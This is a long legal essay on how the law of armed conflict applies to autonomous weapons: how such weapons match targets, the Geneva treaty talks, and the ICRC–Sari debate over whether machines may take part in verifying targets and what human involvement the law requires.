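# Autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict: how the definition affects the human oversight required

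## Background: weapons that choose their own targets, and the law that governs them

Most discussions start from a working definition of an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States dispute the exact wording, but the technology predates that dispute. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) begins its history of the technology with the Mk-24 "Fido", an American torpedo that entered combat in May 1943 and used underwater microphones to find and follow German submarines.

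The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how wars are fought. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over this law, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening those limits. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021) describes the same trend in the technology. Older systems were mostly defensive, often stayed in one place near their operators and recognised a fixed set of targets, while newer ones can cover more ground for longer and recognise more kinds of target.

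### How a weapon comes to choose a target

A soldier who aims an artillery piece chooses where and when the shell will land. In a 2019 paper, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons and is named after a treaty provision, calls this applying force to a "where and when" and contrasts it with applying force to a "what". In the second case, the commander does not know exactly where or when the weapon will strike, because that depends on what its sensors detect.

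The process has the same steps in crude and sophisticated devices. A sensor produces data about the surroundings. The weapon compares the data with a target profile, the stored description of what it should attack, and applies force if they match. In a common type of anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a pressure plate, the comparison is the compression of a spring, and the whole profile is "weight greater than 10 kg". An anti-vehicle mine works the same way with a higher weight threshold, around 150 kg in Article 36's illustration. Other weapons have profiles based on the heat-shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of an incoming missile.

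A profile is always a stand-in for the intended target. The mine was meant to stop enemy soldiers, but a farmer or a cow also weighs more than 10 kg and would set it off. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines in general. A commander who uses it against armoured vehicles in an area with ordinary traffic is also sending it after that traffic. Such errors are harder to foresee when machine learning produces the profile, because people may be unable to tell which features trigger a match, and an object that causes a false match may look nothing like the target to a human.

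A spring either gives way or does not, but cameras and radar receivers detect degrees of resemblance to a target. Somebody therefore has to set a match threshold, the level of certainty the weapon must reach before it attacks. A higher threshold makes the weapon fail to attack some real targets, and a lower one makes it hit more of the wrong things.

Before launch, people set the threshold, decide what category of object the weapon may attack, load the profiles that describe it, and limit where and for how long the weapon may search. Work treats the search limits as a main safeguard in American practice and describes a case where they did not satisfy the Pentagon. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying munition for hunting missile launchers, could search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but defence officials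 declined to field it because they judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

### Seven test cases

People call a very wide range of systems autonomous. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, complains in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) that the term covers too much. Seven systems account for most of the cases that lawyers and diplomats argue about. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study from the University of Exeter, discusses all of them except the small drone.

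- A landmine lies in or on the ground and explodes when a person or vehicle presses on it, touches it or comes near.
- An anti-radiation missile fired at a known radar, such as the American HARM, homes on the emissions of one air-defence radar that its operator has already picked out.
- The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It searches, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement.
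- The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area while it searches. Its operators need not know where any radar is. It compares each emission it picks up with a library of hostile air-defence signatures, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent.
- The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb with a camera and automatic target recognition. In standard use the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. The manufacturer leaves it to the user's own rules whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another.
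- A small drone with terminal guidance flies under a pilot's control until the pilot locks it on to a target, and then finishes its dive alone. The think tank CEPA describes drones in the war in Ukraine that use computer vision to lock on to targets.
- Targeting software proposes targets and applies no force itself. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data and passes suggestions to human analysts. The general name for such software is a decision-support system.

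### The rules that every attack must meet

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. For example, a gun crew may fire on a column of tanks but not on the buses of refugees following it down the same road.

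Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are near it. It forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, a single army lorry parked against a full block of flats is a military objective, but dropping a bomb large enough to bring down the building would break the rule. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the number of deaths does not settle whether the attack was lawful.

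The third rule, precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. One of these steps is target verification, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. Sari takes an example from the British military manual, in which an enemy headquarters on an approved target list may stop being a military objective because the unit has moved out. Staff therefore have to keep checking the list against new information.

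States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. In Sari's survey of national manuals, Norway requires that the target be more likely than not a lawful one, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", Britain rules out an attack only where there is "substantial doubt", and the United States requires an honest belief in good faith. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed standard, since the certainty required should vary with the military advantage at stake and the danger of getting it wrong. That is a sensible reading of the law, but engineers must set a weapon's match threshold at a definite value before launch, and the law doesn't specify one.

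### Treaty, custom and the states outside the Protocol

The fullest written statement of these rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57(2)(a)(i), for instance, sets out the duty to verify targets. As a treaty, the Protocol binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Israel and India have not. This matters here because American and Israeli organisations developed the HARM, the Phalanx, the Harpy, the SPICE-250 and Habsora.

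Customary law largely fills this gap. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it, and it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Distinction and proportionality have this status. Sari, relying on the ICRC's study of customary law, notes that target verification does too. American practice supports this, since the Pentagon's law of war manual puts checking the accuracy and reliability of target information first in its list of feasible precautions.

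The Protocol still matters to a state that has not joined it. Customary law has no official text, so lawyers arguing about what it requires usually start from the Protocol's wording. Nearly all of America's NATO allies are parties and must apply the Protocol when they fight alongside American forces. But the Protocol and customary law differ in places, and a non-party can dispute details that a party cannot. This affects, for example, the duty to review new weapons before use.

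### In, on and out of the loop

Much writing on military robots classifies weapons by a person's role in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes a typology of human command over weapons to the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. With a person in the loop, the weapon performs a step and waits for that person to act before it continues. With a person on the loop, the weapon can carry out the whole attack itself, but someone supervises and can call it off. Work puts the automatic modes of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems in this group. With a person out of the loop, no one supervises the weapon or can step in once it is running.

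These labels describe who can intervene during an attack, but not what people decided beforehand. If nobody can recall an anti-radiation missile or a Harpy after launch, both are out of the loop. But the missile's crew chose a particular radar, while the Harpy's crew chose a type of radar and an area to search. Nobody watches a buried landmine either, and both a soldier and a farmer can match its target profile.

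The term "in the loop" is also imprecise, because it covers both an officer who studies a building for an hour and one who approves a computer's suggestion in seconds. Sari observes that automated tools may in some cases reduce the operator's decision to confirmation.

A single weapon can also move from one label to another. Patriot and Aegis crews can switch back to manual control. Kayser writes that a person watching a video feed approves each strike by the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, but that the manufacturer also advertises "fully autonomous" operation. The label therefore describes how the weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Work points out that it does not require a person in the loop or on it.

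### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the one on mines and booby-traps. The treaty has 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since 2017.

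The group works by consensus, which in practice lets any party block a text and has made progress slow. Its 2020 session ended without an agreed substantive report, and in 2021 it could not agree on how to record its conclusions. On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, it adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument, including a characterisation of the weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week later, records delegates' differing views of the result. The Dutch chair called it monumental. Austria welcomed the agreement but said that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

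Austria wanted the treaty's review conference that November to open negotiations on a binding protocol. The conference did not, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. The parties agreed only that the experts should keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

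There has been agreement for years that the law of armed conflict applies fully to all weapon systems. The expert group reached this conclusion in 2017, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI likewise applies the law to every means and method of warfare. At the September meeting, Russia's delegate argued that, since existing law already applies in full, there is no convincing case for further restrictions or prohibitions. Austria replied that states need a protocol to distinguish what is acceptable from what is not. The dispute raises the question of what calling a weapon "autonomous" adds if the law already covers landmines, the Harpy and guided bombs alike.

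## What it means for a weapon to comply with the law of armed conflict

Lawyers ask separately whether a weapon is unlawful by nature, so that no army may use it against anyone, and whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. Poison gas, for example, is unlawful even if it reaches only enemy soldiers. A rifle is lawful, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it commits a crime.

Whether a weapon is lawful in itself and whether a particular use of it is lawful are separate questions, which are easy to confuse when the weapon is autonomous. A massacre by a drone would not prove that the drone is an unlawful weapon. A Phalanx gun may lawfully fire at an incoming missile, but firing the same gun over a city could still be unlawful.

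### Unlawful weapons and unlawful use

Additional Protocol I gives two general grounds for calling a weapon unlawful by nature. The first, in Article 35, is that it causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning more harm than a legitimate military purpose makes unavoidable. Autonomy has little bearing on this, because an explosive charge causes the same wounds whether a pilot or a computer steers its final approach.

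The other, much more important ground is Article 51(4), which prohibits using weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Both prohibitions are also customary law. Separate treaties ban particular weapons, such as chemical weapons and blinding lasers, so a Harpy filled with nerve gas would be unlawful because of the gas.

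The rules on use apply to each attack. Articles 48, 51 and 52 of Additional Protocol I set out the rules of distinction and proportionality, and Article 57 sets out the rules on precautions. Article 51(4) also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so "indiscriminate" can describe either a weapon or one use of it. In an example from the ICRC, a commander activates a weapon that targets a type of troop carrier in a place where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. That attack is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, even if the same weapon would be lawful somewhere else.

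There are two views of when a weapon is unlawful by nature. The ICRC holds that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance" with the law. That wording probably wouldn't prohibit a Harpy, because an army can use it lawfully against an isolated radar in a desert. On the ICRC's view, whether a Harpy is lawful depends on where its owners normally expect to use it.

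The ICRC considers some autonomous weapons already unlawful by nature. It argues that using a weapon is like firing blind if users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. It has in mind weapons that continue to learn after launch, and complex swarms whose behaviour people can forecast only as probabilities. The argument is stronger for prediction than for explanation. Few gunners could explain how a missile's seeker works, but they can know from testing what it hits and how often. If a weapon changes itself after testing, the results may no longer describe it.

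### Old rules, new weapons and the Martens clause

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of armed conflict still applies to them. The best authority for this is *Menace ou emploi d'armes nucléaires* (1996), the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court found no treaty or customary rule that specifically prohibited nuclear weapons, so it turned to the general law. It wrote that new means of combat had appeared throughout the century "without calling into question the longstanding principles and rules of international law". One of these principles is that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets.

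Both sides in the Geneva talks can cite this opinion. According to ThePrint, the United States shares Russia's view that existing law is sufficient, and the court did apply existing law to a weapon that its drafters had never seen. But the judges also observed that new weapons had made some specific prohibitions necessary, and their examples included dum-dum bullets, asphyxiating gases and mines. The opinion therefore settles that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but leaves open whether that law is enough.

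The court also cited the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague Convention of 1899 and is now in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects civilians and combatants under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The judges considered it an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. The expert group's draft repeats the clause almost word for word.

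At the least, the clause defeats the argument that anything no treaty forbids is allowed. It also gives lawyers a reason to read an unclear rule in favour of the people it protects. Opponents of autonomous weapons could go further and argue that letting a machine select people to kill offends humanity and public conscience, and that this alone makes such weapons unlawful.

The Martens clause is probably not enough to prohibit autonomous weapons by itself. It applies to cases that treaties do not cover, and the treaty rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already cover attacks with these weapons. There is also no agreed way to measure public conscience. Large majorities in the UN General Assembly had condemned nuclear weapons year after year, and the ICJ took the votes as a sign of deep concern. But it did not find that they had created a prohibition, since many states had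 voted against or abstained and some still relied on nuclear deterrence. The court was discussing customary law there, not the Martens clause, but it would be odd if votes too divided to create a customary rule could create the same rule through the clause. The ICRC, which wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, leaves the clause out of its legal analysis.

### Effects that can be "anticipated and limited"

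One test in the expert group's draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances of their use. This test fits autonomy especially well. The ICRC (2021) had already traced the risks of these weapons to the difficulty of anticipating and limiting their effects. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the test was still in the draft report that delegates took into their final session.

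Users must be able to both anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. Before activating it, they must be able to foresee what could set it off and what would happen around the point of impact. They must also be able to confine those effects, for instance by restricting the search area, the time, the number of strikes or the type of target, or by switching the weapon off. A crew might have only one of these abilities. They might confine a weapon to one square kilometre without knowing what it will hit there, or know that it will attack buses but have no way to stop it.

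In the ICRC's analysis, an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because the weapon can then strike without further human action. The user must therefore consider every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

Suppose a crew launches a Harpy to search a patch of open sea for the air-defence radars of enemy warships. Intelligence shows no other shipping there, and the munition will run out of fuel before it can reach the coast. The crew does not know which ship the Harpy will strike, or when. But any ship that matches the target profile will almost certainly be a warship, and no civilians will be near it. The crew can anticipate the effects well enough and has limited them by choosing the place and time.

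Suppose the crew sends the same Harpy over a town where the enemy moves its radars on lorries. Even if the munition identifies a radar perfectly, the attack may be unlawful. If the lorry has stopped beside a full block of flats, the expected civilian deaths could be excessive, and the Harpy cannot account for the people nearby because it compares only radio signals. The crew cannot weigh the harm either, because it does not know where the lorry will be. This use fails the test unless the crew can limit the search to places it has checked, or someone can watch and call off the strike.

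The danger of mistaken identity also depends on the setting. The ICRC compares a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of military submarine with one that searches for utility trucks the enemy has taken over. Merchant ships rarely resemble the submarine, but the trucks of fleeing civilians may look just like those carrying soldiers.

Civilians may be present even at sea, where a fishing fleet could enter the search area. An army might also have good evidence that a town is empty. Compliance depends on what the user can know and control in the place where the weapon is used.

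The test cannot demand certainty, since any artillery shell can go astray and proportionality concerns expected harm, but the draft sets no numerical limit on uncertainty. It ties the test to what the law already requires, and the ICRC likewise treats the test as a practical version of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the expert group's report on the understanding that the elements neither create new obligations nor alter existing ones. If so, a state gains nothing under this test by persuading others that its weapon is not autonomous, because an ordinary bomb whose effects nobody can limit is just as unlawful.

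### From compliance to human involvement

The law of armed conflict has no general rule that a person must approve every strike. Those who think it requires human involvement usually infer this from the other rules. The argument runs as follows:

1. The legal duties in an attack fall on people, not on machines.
2. Some of these duties require evaluative judgements as well as measurements.
3. People cannot make those judgements without information about the actual attack.
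4. People must therefore stay involved enough to make them.

Almost nobody disputes that the duties fall on people. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the expert group's draft states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". This identifies who must answer for an attack, but not when they must act. People who lay a minefield also have duties, though they may be long gone when a mine explodes.

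The claim about evaluative judgements is true of some targets and matters less for others. Proportionality requires such a judgement because no sensor can measure whether civilian harm is excessive. Judgements about people can be equally difficult. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack a thief who wants to help the enemy, because this is direct participation in hostilities, but a thief who wants private gain keeps a civilian's protection. The two thefts look the same on camera. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

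A missile flying towards a warship raises few of these problems. It is a military objective by nature, which means that its military character does not depend on how someone is using it at the time. The captain can decide in advance that the Phalanx may shoot down anything that approaches in that way. This is still a legal judgement, but it covers a class of targets and is unlikely to become outdated within a few minutes.

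The part of the argument most open to dispute is the need for information about the actual attack. In the ICRC's view, commanders must gather up-to-date information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The ICRC gives the example of a requisitioned civilian vehicle, which may be a military objective while it carries soldiers to the front but ceases to be one when that use ends, so an approval could be wrong within hours.

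However, the law requires only what is feasible, and soldiers have always attacked with incomplete information. Gunners who shell a distant trench do not see each person in it. A commander who launches a Harpy over an empty desert may know less than a pilot about where the weapon will strike but more about whether civilians are present. So the information must be good enough for the judgement, but it need not always include the identity of the particular target. The duty to verify targets raises the further question of how late people must keep checking.

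There is also an unstated assumption that people may not hand the evaluative judgement itself to a machine. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack. Better software would not remove this duty, but it might change what the person judges. A commander could spend less time assessing individual targets and more time assessing whether the software is reliable in that place and against that enemy. The more people trust the technology, the more readily they will consider this sufficient.

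With these qualifications, the argument shows that humans must be involved, but it can't show that a person must always be "in the loop", because their involvement can take more than one form. A crew can keep watching and intervene when something changes, or it can restrict the weapon so tightly beforehand that little can change. The Phalanx captain can do both. The crew of a munition that can't be recalled can only restrict it, so the crew's judgement before launch has to cover more.

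### Whether autonomous weapons are unlawful as such

Some lawyers go further and argue that no amount of care by the user can make these weapons lawful. Mary Ellen O'Connell bases part of her case in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* on unpredictability. She describes weapons that roam in search of targets unknown at launch and whose learning software can override the limits people set. A programmer might specify members of Islamic State as targets, she writes, and the system might then "learn" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran because much of the data on the two groups looks alike. She argues that a weapon must count as potentially indiscriminate if nobody can know whom it will attack.

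O'Connell also makes an argument that would hold even if the technical problems were solved. Commanders have a duty to oversee their operations, and she thinks they can fulfil it only under conditions proposed by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey: full awareness of the specific attack, the ability to notice unexpected changes, time to deliberate, and the power to abort. She accepts that this amounts to a ban on autonomous systems. She also argues that human dignity requires a person to be present when the decision to kill is made, because a machine can only imitate compassion. She compares killing by machine to the automated slaughter of cattle. She regards the underlying principles as natural law, which states cannot weaken by treaty or reinterpretation.

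In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), Christopher Ford, an American military lawyer, takes the usual view that autonomy is a capability made up of many technologies, so autonomous weapons cannot be judged lawful or unlawful as a single category. Whether a system meets the law's requirements depends on the system and on how people use it. He concludes that existing law is sufficient for most types of autonomous weapon.

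Part of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. O'Connell has in mind weapons with artificial intelligence that can rewrite their own instructions. The ICRC's definition requires no artificial intelligence and includes mines and the automatic guns on warships. Her argument from unpredictability has little force against a Phalanx, which follows fixed rules in a small space. It is much stronger against a weapon that can discard its limits, because even an empty sea might not make the launch safe. She and the ICRC hold similar views on that class of weapon.

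The arguments from oversight and dignity do not depend on learning software, and if they were statements of current law, they would also prohibit weapons that states may legally use. Nobody deliberates over each person whom an artillery barrage kills, yet artillery is lawful. Landmines are an even stronger example, because a mine kills with no one present to decide. States restricted mines by treaty in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996 and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would hardly have needed these steps if general principles had already made all mines unlawful. O'Connell could reply that natural law does not depend on what states do. That may be a good moral argument, but a government that doesn't share her view of law has little reason to accept it.

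The case against autonomous weapons that target people is narrower and harder to answer. Soldiers who are surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor readings. It adds that sending out large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender may break the rule in Article 40 against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. But it says only that realistic lawful uses are "difficult to envisage". It also asks states for a new prohibition, which would make less sense if existing law already banned all such weapons.

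### Whether autonomy could improve compliance

The United States argues that autonomy may help armed forces obey the law. In statements that O'Connell quotes, it says that these technologies could give states new ways to "reduce the risk of civilian casualties", and that governments should encourage them instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" them. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) cites academic articles on the same idea by Ronald Arkin from 2009 to 2011, including "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems".

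Autonomous weapons could plausibly reduce civilian casualties. A bomb that recognises its target can correct for inaccurate coordinates, and an unmanned weapon can wait for a clearer view because it has no crew to protect. O'Connell objects that lawful conduct in battle would not excuse an unlawful decision to start fighting. That is correct, but it does not affect whether these weapons could reduce civilian casualties.

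That claim needs comparative evidence. Testers would have to give human crews and autonomous weapons the same missions and information, then count the lawful targets each missed and the civilians or civilian objects each hit. The trials would have to include civilian traffic, bad weather and an enemy trying to deceive the sensors. The ICRC warns that hacking, spoofing and countermeasures make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. Good results may not satisfy even the people who commissioned the tests, as the Pentagon's rejection of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System shows.

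Evidence from real operations would have to show that total harm fell, not just the error rate. If an army makes half as many mistakes per strike but carries out three times as many strikes, it makes more mistakes overall. The choice of comparison also matters, because a munition with mediocre target recognition might be safer for civilians than unguided artillery but more dangerous than a guided bomb under close human supervision. The American statements O'Connell quotes are mostly about what the technology could do and contain no such comparison.

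Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so good evidence about how much civilian harm different weapons cause would have legal consequences. The ICRC reasons that the rule may oblige attackers to choose a non-autonomous weapon if it would let a person step in and prevent civilian harm. By the same reasoning, the rule could favour using an available autonomous weapon if it reliably caused less civilian harm in a particular kind of attack.

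## Which legal judgements people must make in an attack, and when

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I sets out a duty to verify targets. In practice many people share the checking and may spread it over weeks, although the article reads as if it were a single act followed by firing. When a weapon chooses its own target, part of the checking happens after launch, possibly with nobody watching. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows this.

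### What verifying a target involves

Sari divides verification into four elements. Suppose an air force suspects that the enemy has hidden a rocket launcher in a quarry.

- **Gathering information.** Staff collect drone pictures, radio intercepts and reports about the object and its surroundings.
- **Assessing reliability.** They ask how recent and accurate this material is, and whether the enemy may have planted a decoy.
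- **Characterising the target in law.** They decide whether the facts make the object a military objective, and whether any other rule forbids attacking it.
- **Individuation.** This is Sari's term for tying those findings to a particular object. Just before firing, the pilot confirms that the vehicle in the sights is the one the staff assessed.

Article 57 expressly mentions only the legal characterisation. Sari infers the other elements from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the Protocol's rules for cases of doubt, and the phrase "the objectives to be attacked".

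NATO's targeting procedure spreads this work over several stages. Intelligence staff find and describe possible targets, and others test the quality of the sources. Each target then goes through a validation review of whether it is lawful, and the commander approves a list. Finally, the crew makes a "positive identification" before attacking. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. She adds that selection begins before the military procedure does, when NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets.

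In Sari's view, planners and crews have fully verified a target only when they make the positive identification. At the validation stage, reviewers are judging a file. By the time an aircraft arrives, that file may be weeks old and the launcher may have driven away.

The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out this duty. Sari prefers the British military manual's position that the duty extends even to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. The test is whether a person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. By that test, an officer who sets a weapon's search area before launch probably shares the duty. It is harder to argue that the duty extends to an engineer who set the match threshold years earlier, without any particular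 attack in mind.

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. The negotiators considered a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" this, but rejected it as unrealistic. An attacker who makes every feasible check and still hits the wrong vehicle has therefore not broken this rule. The same would apply to an attack with an autonomous weapon, so a single mistaken strike would not show that its users had failed in their duty to verify.

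### Why approving a category does not verify an object

A commander who approves "enemy radars" as targets is judging that this kind of object is a military objective. Working air-defence radars contribute to the enemy's military action, and destroying them normally brings a military advantage. But the approval does not establish that a signal detected later comes from one of these radars. Sari makes the same point about mobile rocket launchers, which are military objectives as a class. That classification does not establish whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) is a shorter version of his argument.

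The history of the rule supports this reading. In 1958 the ICRC proposed a rule that separately required a target to belong to a category of recognised military importance and to be "duly identified". National manuals also focus on the particular target. Norway's, for example, requires planners to locate "the right person".

International judges have taken the same approach. In the case of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general tried for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, they looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. Asserting that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls was not enough. The appeal judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević refused to accept that the general character of a zone made attacks there lawful.

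None of these cases involved an autonomous weapon, and in each one people had chosen what to fire at. The cases show that a person or a machine must determine whether the object belongs to the approved category, but they don't settle whether a machine may do this.

### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Before firing an anti-radiation missile such as the HARM, people can complete all four elements by finding a particular radar, checking the intelligence, judging the radar to be a lawful target and aiming the missile at it. The missile's seeker then only improves the accuracy of the strike.

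With the Harpy, people make the legal characterisation for a whole class of targets before launch. They decide that active hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, build the library of radar signatures, set how close a match must be, and choose the area to search. After launch, the Harpy performs the rest of the verification. It gathers information by detecting emissions, assesses its reliability by comparing the emissions with the library, and singles out one emitter as the target.

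Sari considers this a modest delegation because the Harpy matches radar emissions, which are what make a hostile radar a target. It also dives as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to track a target over time. But a close match does not prove that the radar is hostile. A neutral neighbouring state might own the same model, so the choice of search area still matters.

The SPICE-250 can work much like the HARM, with the pilot assigning a particular target to each bomb. Sari considers a more demanding use, in which a weapon of this type searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose locations are unknown. Before launch, people choose these classes and confirm that they are military objectives. They also build the target profiles, set the match threshold and decide which targets take priority. The weapon then searches, classifies each vehicle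 it finds, ranks those that qualify, divides its attack among them, tracks the chosen vehicle and confirms the match before it strikes.

Here the machine does more of the verification. It recognises vehicles by proxy features, which are learned visual patterns that stand in for the legally relevant facts. A radar's emission is part of its military work, but the shape of a gun barrel in a picture is only evidence that the vehicle is a gun, and a drainage pipe on a farm trailer might look similar from some angles. Time also passes between detection and impact, so the weapon must keep following the same vehicle and not switch to one that drives past.

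The manufacturer describes the SPICE-250 as learning the characteristics of its targets before the strike. People can check a profile once the software has finished learning it. But a weapon that could adjust its own profiles or thresholds might change the category that people had approved. Sari says this would make it harder to distinguish applying a legal characterisation from making one.

| Element | HARM fired at a known radar | Harpy searching an area | SPICE-250-type weapon searching for several classes |
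|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People find the radar | People choose the area and the weapon detects emissions | People choose the area and the weapon detects vehicles |
| Assessing reliability | People check the intelligence | People set the match threshold and the weapon applies it to signals | People set the match threshold and the weapon applies it to learned visual features |
| Characterising the target in law | People judge one radar | People judge a class of radars | People judge several classes, unless the weapon can alter its profiles |
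| Individuation | People choose the radar | The weapon matches one emitter | The weapon classifies, ranks and tracks vehicles |

The Harpy and the SPICE-250-type weapon also assess reliability more narrowly than a human analyst does. A match score measures how closely an object resembles a profile, while an analyst can also consider whether the enemy wants the attacker to see that resemblance.

### The dispute over assessments before launch

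The ICRC holds that only people may make legal judgements. Because an autonomous weapon needs no human intervention after activation, the ICRC wants people to assess every possible strike before activating the weapon. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but argues that one begins at activation, which it compares to laying a mine. The protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

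Sari thinks that activation is the wrong moment. One of his three main objections is that technical tasks and legal ones are hard to separate. A weapon that collects sensor data and checks it against a threshold is already doing some of the verification that Article 57 requires. Another is that nobody can verify a particular object before anything has found it.

The remaining objection uses the ICRC's own position that the duty to keep information up to date continues, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves. Sari argues that if the attack begins at activation, the search that follows takes place during the attack, and in a weapon that selects its own targets, only the machine can do the checking.

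Sari concludes that anyone who would bar machines from all legal assessments must either accept that no autonomous weapon could ever be used lawfully, as a few scholars do, or allow machines to carry out some of the assessment. The ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon, so he thinks it must give up its categorical rule against machines making legal assessments.

The ICRC could avoid this choice. It allows machines to perform technical tasks, so it could describe the Harpy's signal matching as a technical check whose reliability the crew has judged for a particular stretch of sea. Pilots already rely on electronic equipment to help them tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and nobody thinks the equipment has taken over their legal duties.

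This answer works well when almost anything that could trigger the weapon would be a lawful target, as with the Harpy over an empty sea, but badly for a weapon that searches for military lorries on a public road. The crew may know that the software performed well in tests, but they can't know in advance that every vehicle the weapon matches will be military. By the ICRC's standard, they should not launch. On Sari's view, they might be allowed to if the machine can identify the vehicles reliably enough.

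Sari does limit delegation. If people can feasibly verify targets with more confidence than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. But human checking may slow an attack so much that its military advantage disappears. In that case, he argues, the law would allow a machine to perform all four elements, provided that it can verify targets well enough and that the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

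He supports this by pointing out that Article 57 specifies who bears the duty but not what tools they may use. A machine can even apply the Protocol's rule that attackers must presume civilian status in case of doubt, by holding fire when its confidence is too low. He considers the objection that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" refer to human thought, and replies that what matters is whether a reasonable commander would accept the confidence threshold.

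His claim that a machine may perform all four elements goes well beyond his two examples, since people characterise the targets in law in both. He also says that no existing system automates the whole process of selecting targets. He is therefore arguing that the law would permit this if the technology were good enough, not that any current weapon is good enough.

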